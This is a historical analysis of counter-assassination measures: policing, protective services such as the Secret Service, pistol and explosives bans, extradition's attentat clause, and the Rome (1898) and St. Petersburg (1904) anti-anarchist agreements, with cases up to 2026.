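Rull's employers paid for discoveries, so he had a reason to create threats that he could then report. Rubino and Bogrov were dangerous because their handlers had lost control of them without noticing. If we count only attacks on rulers, police agents or police money contributed to one death and one near miss, while the Italian police stopped perhaps two serious plots. This comparison probably understates what the police prevented, because plots they stopped quietly left fewer traces than attacks that made the newspapers.

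Jensen (2017), in *The Secret Agent, International Policing, and Anarchist Terrorism*, calls the Italian system the most far-reaching and the British approach arguably the most successful. He thinks Britain's success depended on recruiting and handling informers, secrecy, good relations with local police and handling the press. But the Wyllie case shows why Britain's quiet record is hard to credit to its police alone.

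### Did reform or policing end the attacks?

Jensen concludes that police work helped, but that economic, social and political changes did more, together with deliberate efforts to play down anarchist violence. He thinks heavy repression made the problem worse. France, like Italy, supports this conclusion, because French anarchists moved into the unions from the mid-1890s and the bombings and assassinations faded.

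Italy is the key case, but so much changed there within a few years that no one can tell from it which change mattered most. The economy grew, strikes became legal, the socialist party expanded, intelligence gathering improved and the king got a new guard unit. European police were also sharing more information, partly because of agreements reached at Rome in 1898 and St. Petersburg in 1904. The changes may have helped one another. Jensen observes that police forces with better intelligence tended to become less brutal, so improved policing may have left fewer people with something to avenge.

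The evidence on publicity is mixed. In the 1890s anarchist newspapers circulated assassins' courtroom speeches and treated executed men as martyrs. According to *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*, the Spanish anarchists who attacked Maura, Alfonso and Canalejas between 1902 and 1913 received only brief attention from the anarchist press and none became a martyr, but the attacks in Spain continued. Denying assassins fame may have helped Giolitti, but it was probably not enough to stop attacks where the grievances remained.

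The history of the 1920s and 1930s also complicates Jensen's claim about repression. Dictatorships in Russia, Italy and Spain crushed their anarchist movements, and attacks declined, although returning prosperity also helped. Spain's government in the 1890s was brutal enough to provoke revenge attacks but too weak to stop them. A dictatorship could be that brutal and still stop the attacks, but it killed far more people than the assassins did. After a gunman killed the Leningrad party leader Sergei Kirov in 1934, Stalin used the murder as an excuse to destroy his perceived enemies (Thomson, 2025, *The politics of murder*).

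Another explanation, from Rapoport, is that the First World War reduced enthusiasm for assassination. That could apply to the 1920s, but it cannot explain why attacks in France and Italy had faded more than a decade earlier.

### Sarajevo and the response of governments

Jensen focuses mainly on whether a government's response leads to more attacks. Ball also considers how much harm a single assassination does. In an interview in the University of Leeds' *Death to Order*, he says the reactions of states, especially great powers, have given modern assassination its "potent charge". In Ware's summary of the book's argument, the target state's response often matters as much as the attacker's skill.

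In *Ireland and the assassination culture of imperial Britain*, Ball's model of a good response is the "liberal script" that the British prime minister Herbert Asquith set out after Wyllie's murder. Asquith described assassins as a small, desperate group who did not speak for a whole people. Under this script, the government should therefore punish the killers quickly and avoid making them look important. It should also expect to lose some officials. When Irish republicans killed Sir Henry Wilson, a former head of the army, in London in 1922, the cabinet cited the Wyllie case as its precedent. The courts tried the gunmen quickly, and the government avoided a major political trial.

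The script did not reliably prevent more killing. The group behind Wyllie's murder went on to kill a senior British official in India. British officials departed from the script at times. British forces shot people at a Dublin football match in 1920, hours after the IRA had killed a dozen officers, and in 1924 Lord Allenby overthrew the Egyptian government after an assassination in Cairo. Even Wilson's murder had larger consequences than Ball's account suggests. It led London to press the new Irish government to act against the republicans occupying the Four Courts in Dublin, and the attack on the building began the Irish Civil War. Ball's evidence shows more about how governments can limit the political effects of an assassination than about how they can prevent the next one. The Spectator's *Assassinations have an awkward tendency to backfire* (2025) quotes his view that "the real danger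 was support for assassination."

The murder of Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo is Ball's worst case. Gavrilo Princip wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule and did not foresee a world war. The Austrian government tried to link the killing to the Serbian state. Serbian officers had helped arm the conspirators, but Ware quotes Ball's judgment that the Austrians had no proof of the state's guilt and relied on the general direction of Serbian policy. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month after the murder. The resulting war killed or wounded more than 35 million people.

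Oxford University Press (2022) similarly blames the war on statesmen who failed to resolve the crisis, rather than on Princip's shots. Other governments had suffered assassinations since 1894 without starting a war. Paul Miller-Melamed argues in his history of the assassination, according to a review in The Critic, that no power directly sought a world war, but that Austria-Hungary alone chose military action immediately after the murder, despite the risk of starting one.

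But Sarajevo is an extreme case, and Austria-Hungary had been in conflict with Serbia for years. A government that wants a war may find another reason to start one, so the assassination's contribution is hard to measure. We also learn little from Sarajevo about what makes assassinations more frequent. A calm response in Vienna would have saved millions of lives, but it might not have made later assassinations less likely.

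### What evidence could separate the causes?

A count of failed and foiled plots in each country would help explain the decline more than another list of victims. If Italy became safer because its police improved, the number of plots they discovered should have stayed level or risen after 1900 while serious attempts fell. If fewer people wanted to kill the king, both numbers should have fallen. The plots of 1906 and 1911 show that some people still wanted to kill him, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. Historians would need the same figures for the 1890s, but many plots must have escaped notice then, when Italy's prime minister complained that the country had almost no detective service.

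Studying places where only one thing changed would also help. Argentina's crackdown began when its anarchist community was already large, so researchers could test the revenge theory better with the dates of arrests, strikes and attacks there than with the Italian record. To test the effect of newspapers, they could compare the months after a widely reported assassination with those after one that few papers covered. Some imitation is likely, since Czolgosz had closely followed the reports about Bresci.

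Police archives are the best source for plots that nobody carried out, but researchers would have to check each case for paid informers. Otherwise they would count plots the police had created as plots the police had prevented.

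## What did organised bodyguarding achieve?

Italy's new royal guard was one of several protective services that governments set up between 1883 and 1914. These were permanent official bodies whose job was to guard leaders. Rulers had employed guards for thousands of years, but these were mostly soldiers or household attendants who worked as the ruler pleased. Jensen thinks the change around 1900 was almost a revolution, because protection had never been systematic before.

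| Country | Service | Date | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Special Branch of the London police | 1883 | Fenian bombings |
| Germany | Berlin police guard for the Kaiser | 1890s | Anarchist attacks elsewhere in Europe |
| Italy | Special police unit for the king | Autumn 1900 | Murder of Umberto I |
| United States | Secret Service, full-time | 1902 | Murder of William McKinley |
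| Greece | Security service for the royal family and senior figures | January 1914 | Murder of George I |

### From doormen to a permanent guard

The United States has the fullest record of protecting its leaders. The Warren Commission's *A Brief History of Presidential Protection*, an appendix to the official report on John F. Kennedy's assassination, starts with Thomas Jefferson, who walked to his inauguration without a guard. Richard Lawrence's attempt to kill Andrew Jackson in 1835 did not lead to better protection, and Jackson's successor rode alone in the woods near the White House.

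In November 1864 four Washington policemen became Abraham Lincoln's bodyguards. On the night Booth shot him, the officer on duty had left his post to watch the play and then gone for a drink. Congress investigated the assassination but did nothing to protect later presidents, perhaps because people saw the murder as a product of the Civil War. James Garfield had no guard when Guiteau shot him sixteen years later, and his death did not lead to a presidential guard either.

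The Treasury created the Secret Service in 1865 to catch counterfeiters, and the agency began guarding presidents almost by accident. In 1894, while investigating a plot against Grover Cleveland, it posted a few men to the White House. Two agents followed Cleveland's carriage in a buggy until opposition newspapers publicised this so heavily that he told the agents to stop.

Three Secret Service agents, four detectives and four soldiers stood guard near McKinley at the public reception in Buffalo where Czolgosz shot him. One of the agents usually stood at the president's side, but that day he had moved to make room for McKinley's secretary and his host.

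The Secret Service took full-time responsibility for the president in 1902, with two men. Congress first paid for the work in 1906 and had to renew the authority every year until 1951. The White House detail grew from five men in 1914 to 37 early in the Second World War. Theodore Roosevelt, the first president to live under the new system, thought the agents would be useless against a real assault. He still called them "a very small but very necessary thorn in the flesh", because they kept sightseers and cranks away.

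### What the services do

Much of the work happens before the leader arrives. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Secret Service* (2026) describes how an advance team walks through a site with local police, notes its weak points and asks for the people and equipment it needs. On the day, the Secret Service keeps crowds at a distance, screens people who come close and moves the leader in armored vehicles. It also keeps some movements secret. Away from events, analysts collect reports of threats and decide which ones to investigate.

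Advance checks, screening and threat assessment mainly reduce the share of attackers who get through. Armor should make attacks less deadly, as should agents who shield the leader and rush him away. Visible security may also deter some people from trying.

The attack on Harry Truman in November 1950 is an example of physical protection working without warning. Two Puerto Rican nationalists tried to shoot their way into Blair House, where Truman was living while builders repaired the White House. Guards stopped them outside. One attacker and one policeman died, and Truman was unhurt.

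### The reforms after Dallas

Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy with a rifle in Dallas on November 22, 1963. *The Protection of the President*, a chapter of the Warren Commission's 1964 report, most harshly criticizes the Secret Service's threat assessment. The Service had 12 specialists and 3 clerks to handle about 50,000 case files. It regularly reviewed about 400 people and considered about 100 of them serious risks. An agent who checked the list two weeks before the Dallas trip found nobody from the area on it.

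The FBI knew a lot about Oswald, who had once defected to the Soviet Union, but it did not tell the Secret Service about him. FBI agents had instructions to pass on threats against the president, and Oswald had made none that they knew of. The Commission thought both agencies had interpreted their duties too narrowly.

The FBI then widened its criteria and sent the Secret Service more than 5,000 names in the first four months of 1964. Assassins had killed four presidents in a century, so almost no one on such a list would ever attack one. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, worried about the personal liberty of the people his agents reported. The Commission shared his concern and doubted that even a later set of criteria would have identified Oswald. It noted that four earlier attackers, including Guiteau and Czolgosz, had no serious record of violence.

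Other reforms after Kennedy's assassination were more concrete. His car had a removable plastic roof that could not have stopped a bullet. The White House had not had a car with any protection against gunfire since 1953, partly because nobody could make a bulletproof top light enough to remove. The Secret Service developed a better-protected car, began inspecting buildings along motorcade routes and asked for 205 more agents, at a cost of about $3 million over 20 months. President Johnson promised a senior study group on protection, according to the Miller Center's *They're More Likely to Get Me Killed*. In 1965 Congress made killing a president a federal crime, which it had not been when Kennedy died.

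The Commission did not claim that its proposals would make presidents safe. According to Time's *The Secret Service Trying to Protect the Unprotectable*, Hoover had testified that absolute security would almost require a police state.

### Did protection work?

Worldwide, serious attempts per leader fell by about two-thirds between the 1910s and 2004, while the share that killed the leader stayed near 25 percent. We would expect this if protective services mostly deterred attackers or caught them early. Better shielding and armor should also have made attempts less deadly, but deadlier weapons could have offset that effect, as could security that deterred only the less skilled attackers.

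But the fall in attempts has other possible causes. The number of states more than tripled, and the anarchist movement, which produced many of the early attackers, faded. Three of the five services in the table above began just after an assassin had killed the head of state, and an unusually bad period is usually followed by some improvement even if the new guards achieve nothing.

King Umberto of Italy faced three serious attempts in 22 years, the last of them fatal. His son Victor Emmanuel III, whom the new police unit guarded, faced three in 46 years and survived them all. The rate halved, but this could be chance. If the six attempts had fallen at random across the two reigns, three or more would have fallen in Umberto's about three times in ten.

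American presidents show almost the opposite of the global pattern. These figures take the attacks on presidents and presidents-elect in the Congressional Research Service's count and add the shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026:

| Period | Attacks | Attacks per 100 years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1901, no full-time service | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1902–1963, full-time service | 3 | 4.8 | 1 |
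| 1964–2026, after the Dallas reforms | 6 | 9.5 | 0 |

Attacks on American presidents did not become rarer after full-time protection began. Two of the last six are borderline, since one of Gerald Ford's two attackers never fired and a man in 1994 shot at the White House from outside. Leaving those two out still gives 6.3 attacks per 100 years. Protection does not seem to have deterred people from attacking, although nobody knows how many more would have tried without it.

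Lethality fell from three deaths in four attacks to one in nine. If protection made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5 percent of the time. Better medicine is the main rival explanation. Garfield and McKinley both died of infected wounds that modern surgeons could probably have treated. If they had lived, the figures would be one in four and one in nine, too small a difference to show that protection helped. But bodyguards can also help victims get treated sooner. In 1981 an agent noticed that Ronald Reagan was bleeding from the mouth and sent the car straight to a hospital, which probably saved his life.

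### Failures and official findings

Some leaders died because they went without protection. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, sent his bodyguards home one day in February 1986. Later that day, a gunman shot him on a Stockholm street as he walked home from the cinema with his wife. A protective service can do little for a leader who declines it, and the Warren Commission found that almost every American president had resented his guards.

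In other cases the guards failed. In October 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards shot her dead, months after she had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine. Yigal Amir, an Israeli law student who opposed the peace agreements with the Palestinians, killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin with a pistol after a rally in Tel Aviv in November 1995. Israel's Shamgar Commission blamed the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, for letting strangers get near Rabin's car and for responding inadequately to the threat from Jewish extremists. The service had received a tip that described Amir without naming him.

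A man with a homemade gun shot and killed Shinzo Abe, a former Japanese prime minister, at a campaign speech in Nara in July 2022. Japan's National Police Agency concluded that officers had left a gap in the watch around him and that better planning would probably have prevented the murder. The agency's chief resigned, and the agency began checking local protection plans in advance.

The most closely studied recent failure is the attack on Donald Trump, then a former president and a candidate, in Butler, Pennsylvania, on July 13, 2024. Thomas Crooks wounded Trump and two spectators with a rifle and killed a third, Corey Comperatore. A Secret Service sniper then killed Crooks. The Secret Service admitted "operational failures" in its *Mission Assurance Inquiry Summary* (2024). An independent panel faulted the agency for communicating poorly and not securing the building Crooks fired from,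 according to WHYY's *Panel looking into Trump assassination attempt says Secret Service needs ‘fundamental reform’* (2024). The panel warned that such an attack would happen again without major changes.

Later inquiries found problems with information sharing. The chairman's report from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) found that agents who knew about a suspicious man did not tell Trump's closest guards, who could have kept him off the stage. GAO found that ten days before the rally, intelligence agencies told senior Secret Service officials of a threat to Trump, but the officials did not tell the rally's planners. According to The Washington Times (2025), local police said they would have secured the rally differently had they known. Press reports identified that threat as an Iranian plot, and Crooks had no known link to Iran, so the warning might have brought more guards to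 Butler but would not have led anyone to Crooks.

The Washington Examiner's *Secret Service briefed on threat to Trump ten days before Butler shooting* reports that GAO made eight recommendations in 2025, including a checklist of each agent's tasks. GAO's audit the following year examined whether the Secret Service learns from its mistakes. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2025 the agency recorded 83 security incidents and changed its protection policies after 25 of them. Many of the other 58 may have needed no change, but the agency does not require staff to record why they made no change. It had missed its four-year deadline for reviewing eight of its 22 protection policies, and it did not update its policies on civilian drones until after the Butler shooting, though it had encountered such drones since 2015.

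Better policies may matter less than this suggests. GAO also found that the existing policies were too broad to make clear who should do what, so the agents who secured the Butler rally did not consult them.

### Two attacks that guards stopped

In September 2024 a Secret Service agent spotted a gunman at Trump's golf course in West Palm Beach, Florida, before he could fire at Trump. The gunman never used his weapon, so this does not count as a serious attempt, and a list of shootings would omit one of the agency's clearest successes.

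The shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in Washington, an annual event for journalists and politicians, was a closer call. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment Charges Cole Tomas Allen with Attempt to Assassinate the President*, on April 25, 2026 Allen ran through a screening checkpoint with a shotgun, heading for the stairs to the ballroom where Trump was, and shot a Secret Service officer in the chest. The officer fired back five times and missed, but Allen fell and officers held him down. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors added an armed terrorism charge in November (Blair, 2026, *Man accused in White House Correspondents' Dinner shooting*), and the trial is set for September 2027 (KSL, *September 2027 trial date set for charged White House correspondents' dinner attacker*).

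The checkpoint worked in that the attacker never reached the ballroom. But he did get past it, and all five shots missed, so luck may have played a part.

### The secret flight from Ankara

Bodyguards also act on warnings that nobody can confirm. On July 8, 2026, the Secret Service secretly moved Trump from Air Force One to a smaller plane as he was leaving a NATO summit in Ankara, Turkey. Holland (2026) reports in *Credible missile threat led to secret aircraft switch for Trump, source says* that the agency had received a warning of a shoulder-fired missile and judged it credible and imminent. Air Force One left separately, carrying Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who knew about the switch, along with other officials and 13 journalists.

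American intelligence officials were less convinced by the warning, which came from Israel. One official described it as "low confidence", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CIA had ‘low confidence’ in Iranian threat before Trump switched planes*. A Turkish official told Reuters that Turkish intelligence had no evidence to support the warning, according to a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026).

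The Secret Service could reasonably act on a warning that analysts doubted. Even if the chance of a fatal attack on Air Force One was only one in a thousand, that was more risk than the average national leader faced in four months of 2004, and changing planes was an easy way to avoid it. But the same risk applied to the people who stayed on the first plane. According to one of Holland's sources, officials let it fly because Trump's enemies intended to attack but had no clear plan. That reason also weakens the case for moving Trump.

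Acting on every warning also gives influence to whoever supplies the warnings. Some American officials suspected that Israel shared such intelligence partly to shape Trump's policy, though the Israeli embassy disputed this. Trump had considered Israeli intelligence about an Iranian attempt to kill him before he ordered the strikes on Iran in February. Nobody attacked either plane in July, so we cannot tell from the episode whether the warning was right.

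### Money and distance

The Secret Service averaged 513 staff in fiscal year 1963 and has about 8,000 today, though many of them investigate financial crime. GAO found that the agency's budget rose between 2015 and 2025 while the number of people it protected fluctuated.

Bodyguarding also reduces leaders' contact with the public. After Garfield's murder, the New York Tribune predicted that the president would become "the prisoner of forms and restrictions", but this took longer than the newspaper expected. Kennedy had his car stop twice in Dallas so that he could greet people, and the Secret Service doubted at the time that any president would regularly ride under a fixed roof. Presidents now do so routinely. Fear can restrict a leader even without guards' advice. Kaiser Wilhelm II stayed away from Egypt in 1898 because he feared the Italian anarchists living there.

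The organizers held the Correspondents' Dinner again in July 2026, with a smaller crowd and at a hotel that was easier to secure (Deese, 2026, *WHCA dinner do-over features enhanced security measures and fewer crowds*). CBS News' *Secret Service warns of sharp rise in threat levels* (2026) reports that the agency was cautious because threats since January were nearly 40 percent higher than a year earlier. But threats are a poor guide to attacks, since most people who threaten a president never try to kill him, and Oswald never threatened Kennedy.

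### Do attackers turn to people with less protection?

When guards make one person harder to reach, an attacker may choose someone else. In 1972, Arthur Bremer followed Richard Nixon, could not get close enough, and instead shot George Wallace, a candidate for president, leaving him paralyzed. Attackers also change targets for reasons unrelated to security. Giuseppe Zangara meant to kill President Herbert Hoover in Washington, but feared that the cold would hurt his bad stomach. He shot at President-elect Franklin Roosevelt in Miami in 1933 instead, and killed Anton Cermak, the mayor of Chicago, who was nearby.

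Congress has often extended protection to the kind of person an assassin has just attacked. Theodore Roosevelt had no Secret Service guard when a gunman wounded him in 1912, a few years after he left office, and former presidents gained a temporary right to one only in 1962. Presidential candidates gained protection after the murder of Robert F. Kennedy in 1968. People below that level usually had little protection. British colonial officials worked with few guards while nationalists hunted them. Ware quotes Ball's remark that state protection was "the core signifier of the elite".

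Two American killings in 2025 fit this pattern only partly. In June a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. In September another gunman killed the commentator Charlie Kirk as he spoke at a university in Utah. Both victims had far less protection than a president. But prosecutors said that Hortman's killer had a list of other Democratic politicians, most of them also lightly guarded, and that Kirk's killer had objected to Kirk's views in particular. There is no sign that either man first wanted to kill a president and gave up.

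So better protection for presidents probably did not cause these two deaths, though it does nothing to prevent such attacks. Ware cites a finding that threats against American public officials reached a record in 2025, and governments could not guard every possible target the way they guard presidents. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. Keeping one officer beside each of them day and night would take roughly five officers per legislator, or 37,000 in all, more than four times the staff of the Secret Service.

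## Did weapon bans and international agreements work?

No government could afford bodyguards for everyone an assassin might attack, so rulers also tried to keep weapons out of assassins' hands and to deny them refuge abroad. The weapon bans had little visible effect. Extradition and quiet information-sharing between police forces did more, although nobody has identified a ruler who was saved by a treaty.

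### Bans on pistols

Maximilian I, the Holy Roman Emperor, banned wheellock guns in his Austrian lands in 1517 and across the empire a year later, because people could hide them under their clothes, ready to fire. The gun was so new that historians know of no assassin who had used one by then, so he acted about as early as any ruler could. Even so, the imperial cities of Nuremberg and Augsburg became leading centers of wheellock making, and by the middle of the century German cavalrymen were carrying the guns into battle. Once armies wanted pistols, there were too many workshops and soldiers for a ban on civilians to hold. By most accounts, Gérard bought his pistols in Delft shortly before he murdered William of Orange, from a member of William's own guard and with money William had given him.

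In 1541, England's Parliament set a minimum length of about a yard for handguns, which made them hard to hide, and allowed only wealthy people to own them. Elizabeth I issued a proclamation against pocket pistols in July 1579, days after a stray shot on the Thames hit a man rowing her barge, and in 1594 she banned wheellocks near royal palaces. Governments that keep repeating a ban are usually struggling to enforce it, though Elizabeth also had new reasons to be afraid each time.

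The ban did not stop John Somerville, a young Catholic from Warwickshire, from setting out for London with a pistol in October 1583. The authorities arrested him because he told people along the way that he meant to shoot Elizabeth I.

Nobody counted pistols in the sixteenth century, so we can't say whether fewer people carried them after a ban. But even a perfect ban would have achieved little, since pistols added at most 0.2 percentage points to an eighteenth-century monarch's annual risk of assassination, and some attackers would have used a knife instead.

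### Explosives laws

Dynamite should have been easier to control than pistols, because it came from a few factories and had obvious industrial buyers. Jensen lists four countries in northern and central Europe that passed laws against the criminal use of explosives in the mid-1880s, and France followed in 1892.

| Country | Date | What the law did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 1883 | Punished possession without a lawful purpose, as well as causing explosions | Fenian bombings until 1885 |
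| Germany | June 1884 | Required police permission to make, sell or possess explosives | Few anarchist bombings |
| Austria | May 1885 | Similar permits and penalties | Few anarchist bombings, but the police had already suppressed the movement |
| Belgium | May 1886 | Punished criminal use | Anarchist bombings in the 1890s |
| France | April 1892 | Allowed the death penalty for bombing buildings | Bombings in Paris until 1894 |

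Britain passed its explosives law in a single day, just after police found a bomb factory in Birmingham. Most of the Fenians' best-known attacks in London came after the law passed. Britain could not enforce it against sellers in the United States, and investigators traced the dynamite in devices left at London railway stations in 1884 to an American manufacturer.

The British law did make it easier to convict people before they attacked anyone. In 1892 a court used it to imprison four anarchists from Walsall, in the English Midlands, for plotting to make bombs. A man paid by the police had encouraged the plot, so the convictions may have removed little danger.

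The French law seems to have had no immediate effect. According to Deflem's *Wild Beasts Without Nationality* (2005), a study of early police cooperation, eleven bombings killed nine people in Paris between March 1892 and June 1894, and most of that period came after the law. The bombings then stopped, but by that time the government had also passed two harsher laws against anarchist propaganda and associations, and many anarchists were turning to the unions.

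Germany looks like the best case for strict permits, but they were one of several measures. It had outlawed socialist organizations in 1878, and in 1885 it executed the leader of a plot to blow up the Kaiser. The permits also did not prevent attacks with other objects. In 1901 a man in Bremen threw a piece of iron at Wilhelm II and cut his face.

The explosives laws targeted a weapon that killed few rulers. Abolishing dynamite would barely have lowered a leader's annual risk of assassination, and would have raised it if enough bombers had switched to revolvers, which people in Britain could buy without a police certificate until 1920. Bombs killed far more people in cafés, theaters and processions than rulers, and the case for the laws rests on protecting those people.

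### The attentat clause

A government can ask another country to extradite, or formally hand over, a suspect who has fled there. In 1833 Belgium, which had won independence through a revolt three years earlier, passed a law that forbade extradition for political crimes. Other countries copied the rule. It protected failed rebels from vengeful rulers and spared the host country from having to judge its neighbors' quarrels. But it also let an assassin argue against extradition on the grounds that killing a king was a political crime.

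In September 1854, somebody tried to blow up a train carrying Napoleon III. French prosecutors accused Jules and Célestin Jacquin, two Frenchmen living in Belgium, and a French court sent them for trial, according to a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. France asked Belgium to extradite Célestin. Belgian courts disagreed about whether an attempt on a monarch's life was a political crime, according to another report to the Chamber. France eventually withdrew the request but pressed Belgium to change its law.

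In 1856 Belgium added a provision to its extradition law, the *Loi sur les extraditions*, that is still in force. It says that an attack on the head of a foreign government or a member of his family does not count as a political offense if it amounts to murder, assassination or poisoning. This treaty term became known as the attentat clause, from the French word for such an attack. It removes one ground for refusing extradition, but it creates no new crime, and the courts still have to decide whether the evidence justifies a handover. The original clause did not cover attacks on ministers and governors, so a man who killed an interior minister could still claim protection as a political offender.

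The United States first accepted the clause in an 1882 treaty with Belgium, less than a year after Guiteau shot Garfield, and few Americans noticed. But the clause protected every head of state, however he ruled. When the government agreed to the same terms with Russia, thousands of Polish immigrants protested in Chicago, and critics objected to promising the tsar that his enemies would find no refuge.

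Britain refused to adopt the clause. In December 1898 Sir Kenelm Digby, the senior official at the Home Office, argued that English courts would hardly treat the murder of Empress Elisabeth as political anyway, though he conceded that the murder of the Russian emperor might be a different question. British judges had already handed over an anarchist without the clause. In 1894 France sought Théodule Meunier for bombing an army barracks and a café, where two people died. The court ruled that anarchists were the enemies of all governments, so their crimes were not part of a struggle over who should govern. Meunier was returned to France, where he received a life sentence. Jensen (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of the ‘Social Crime’ in Legal Theory*, links the ruling to an 1892 resolution by the Institute of International Law, a body of eminent jurists, declaring that attacks on the basis of all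 social organization were not political offenses.

The extradition clause could only have deterred assassins who hoped to escape across a border. Anarchists killed seven rulers and consorts between 1894 and 1912. Police or bystanders seized six of the killers at or near the scene, and the seventh, Pardiñas, shot himself. Jensen notes that anarchists more often accepted capture and possible martyrdom than planned to die in the attack.

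The clause mattered more for accomplices and for attackers who failed and fled. Lev Hartmann, who took part in the attempt to dynamite Alexander II's train in November 1879, escaped to Paris. France arrested him, refused Russia's extradition request and let him leave for England. A treaty with an attentat clause would have made the refusal harder to justify, though Russia was unpopular enough that France might have found another reason to refuse.

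### The Rome conference of 1898

Luigi Lucheni, an Italian, stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Geneva on September 10, 1898, giving the Italian, Austrian and Swiss governments a direct interest in the crime. Within a week, the Austrian foreign minister proposed an international police league to the Swiss. Nothing came of this, but on September 29 Italy invited the European states to a conference.

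The conference met in Rome from November 24 to December 21, with 54 delegates from 21 countries by Deflem's count. The proceedings were secret, but six days after the close a New Zealand newspaper printed one of the main recommendations, a bureau to link national police forces "independently of diplomacy" (Evening Post's *The Anarchism Conference*).

Switzerland wanted the Rome anti-anarchist conference to produce only a list of non-binding suggestions. Its president, Eugène Ruffy, told the Swiss delegates to avoid drawing attention to themselves and to let others object first whenever possible. In his instructions (*Directions aux délégués suisses à la Conférence anti-anarchique de Rome*, printed in 1994), he rejected any duty to expel foreign anarchists and any special measures against newspapers. But he was ready to accept an understanding between police forces, and he wanted governments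 to warn one another promptly when dangerous anarchists moved.

The final protocol resembled what the Swiss had hoped for. Every country except Britain signed it, but each remained free to decide which proposals to adopt.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory death penalty for assassinating a head of state | Not generally adopted |
| Limits on press coverage of anarchists | Few countries acted |
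| No anarchist act to count as political in extradition cases | Reached only a few treaties |
| Attentat clause | In most European extradition treaties by 1914 |
| A central office in each country to watch anarchists | Adopted in several countries |
| A common method of describing suspects | Wider use by European police |

Even Italy, which hosted the conference, did not adopt the proposal for a death penalty. It had abolished capital punishment in 1889, so Bresci received a life sentence for killing King Umberto. The conference also contradicted itself in defining anarchism. It declared that anarchism had nothing to do with politics, but in the same document it asked governments to restrict anarchist opinions.

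The police measures lasted because they required less from parliaments. *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914* (Liang, 1980) describes how the new offices were to work. Staff were to send news by telephone and telegraph, without the formal greetings of official letters. The Austrian office, in the Vienna police headquarters, kept files on important anarchists at home and abroad. It could write directly to its counterparts and was expected to share information without being asked. Previously, such a message might have had to pass through two foreign ministries.

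The shared system for describing suspects, the *portrait parlé* or "spoken portrait", addressed the lack of photographs that police could send quickly. Officers described fixed features of the face, such as the shape of the ear and forehead, in standard terms that colleagues elsewhere could understand. Jean Viguié, the head of the French detective police, promised a "universal eye" that would see through any disguise. The method took sixty hours of lessons to learn. It could help police recognize someone they already had on file, but not an attacker they had no record of.

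Jensen thinks the most important result was an agreement among police officials to share more information, which was never written into the protocol. Sir Howard Vincent, the British delegate and founder of Scotland Yard's detective division, arranged the two secret meetings where they made this agreement, although Britain refused to sign the public commitments.

Vincent claimed that the conference prevented anarchist outrages for a year and a half, which is hard to believe. The five rulers and consorts killed between 1894 and 1901 died about 22 months apart on average, so eighteen quiet months would have been normal without a conference. Three years passed between the murders of Carnot and Cánovas. Vincent may also have meant lesser attacks, but nobody has shown which ones the conference prevented.

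Bresci then shot Umberto in July 1900, 19 months after the conference ended. He had come from Paterson, New Jersey, and the conference had included only European states. Even if the signatories had shared all their files, Italy would not have learned what was happening in Paterson.

### The St. Petersburg Protocol

McKinley's murder gave the conservative monarchies a reason to try again. In November 1901 Russia, with German support, sent other governments a memorandum proposing to revive the Rome program. Ten states signed the resulting secret agreement in St. Petersburg on March 14, 1904: Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Romania, Serbia, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire.

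The agreement was narrower and more practical than the Rome protocol. Each state was to have a central office for anarchist matters that would communicate directly with the others. It also set out how a state should expel a foreign anarchist and tell the police of his home country. Spain and Portugal joined in June 1904. Switzerland took part without formally signing, and Luxembourg made a separate agreement with Germany and Russia.

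The four most important absentees had different reasons, as Jensen explains:

- **Italy** feared that other countries would send back thousands of Italian anarchists whom it had no legal means of keeping out. Its lawyers also saw expulsion to the home country as extradition in disguise.
- **The United States** had no national police force that could do its share. The Senate could not ratify a secret treaty in public session, and the secretary of state, John Hay, disliked both the Germans and the Russians.
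- **France and Britain** declined to sign but were willing to help other governments in police matters.

According to Liang, an Austrian diplomat in Bern reported that the Swiss could tolerate joining three conservative great powers, but were less happy to stand beside Turkey, Serbia and Bulgaria while the liberal powers stayed away.

Large anarchist communities lived in Italy, France, Britain and the Americas, all outside the protocol. Russia's political police ran their foreign operations from Paris, and Jensen reports that historians of that service give the protocol little credit for the service's work. In 1913 Spain asked Germany to invite Italy, the United States and four Latin American countries to join, but none did.

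Between 1907 and 1912, assassins killed the prime ministers of Bulgaria, Russia and Spain and the king of Portugal, all countries that had joined the protocol. No national leader of Italy, the United States, France or Britain, which had not joined, was assassinated between its signing and the war. This does not show that the protocol was harmful. Governments that felt threatened had more reason to sign, anarchists were probably not responsible for the deaths in Bulgaria and Portugal, and the police had employed the man who killed Stolypin, Russia's prime minister. Still, the record makes it hard to believe that membership offered much protection.

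The arrangement was weakening before the war. In late 1913 Switzerland stopped delivering expelled Italian anarchists straight to the Italian police and insisted on diplomatic channels. Sweden, Norway and Portugal soon made similar demands. Domestic politics was undoing the direct contact between police forces that had been the protocol's main purpose. Germany and its allies kept using the agreement until the end of the war.

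Cooperation between pairs of countries was more useful. In 1893 French police learned of plans to kill Wilhelm II and his chancellor and warned Berlin, although France and Germany were rivals and no general agreement existed. France, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the German states made bilateral deals in the mid-1890s to share information on anarchists, and Argentina and Italy agreed in 1897 to tell each other when known anarchists sailed. Italy, which had refused to sign the St. Petersburg Protocol, relied on its own consuls abroad for the arrests in Genoa and Turin in 1911, before its king visited the Turin exhibition.

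Jensen knows of no specific case in which the Rome or St. Petersburg agreement stopped a terrorist, but he thinks the agreements contributed to better intelligence in general, which probably prevented some attacks in Italy. That seems fair. Officers who had met in Rome may have found it easier to write to each other later, but any help they gave each other as a result would leave few traces in an archive and be hard to distinguish from help they would have given anyway.

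### Interpol's origins

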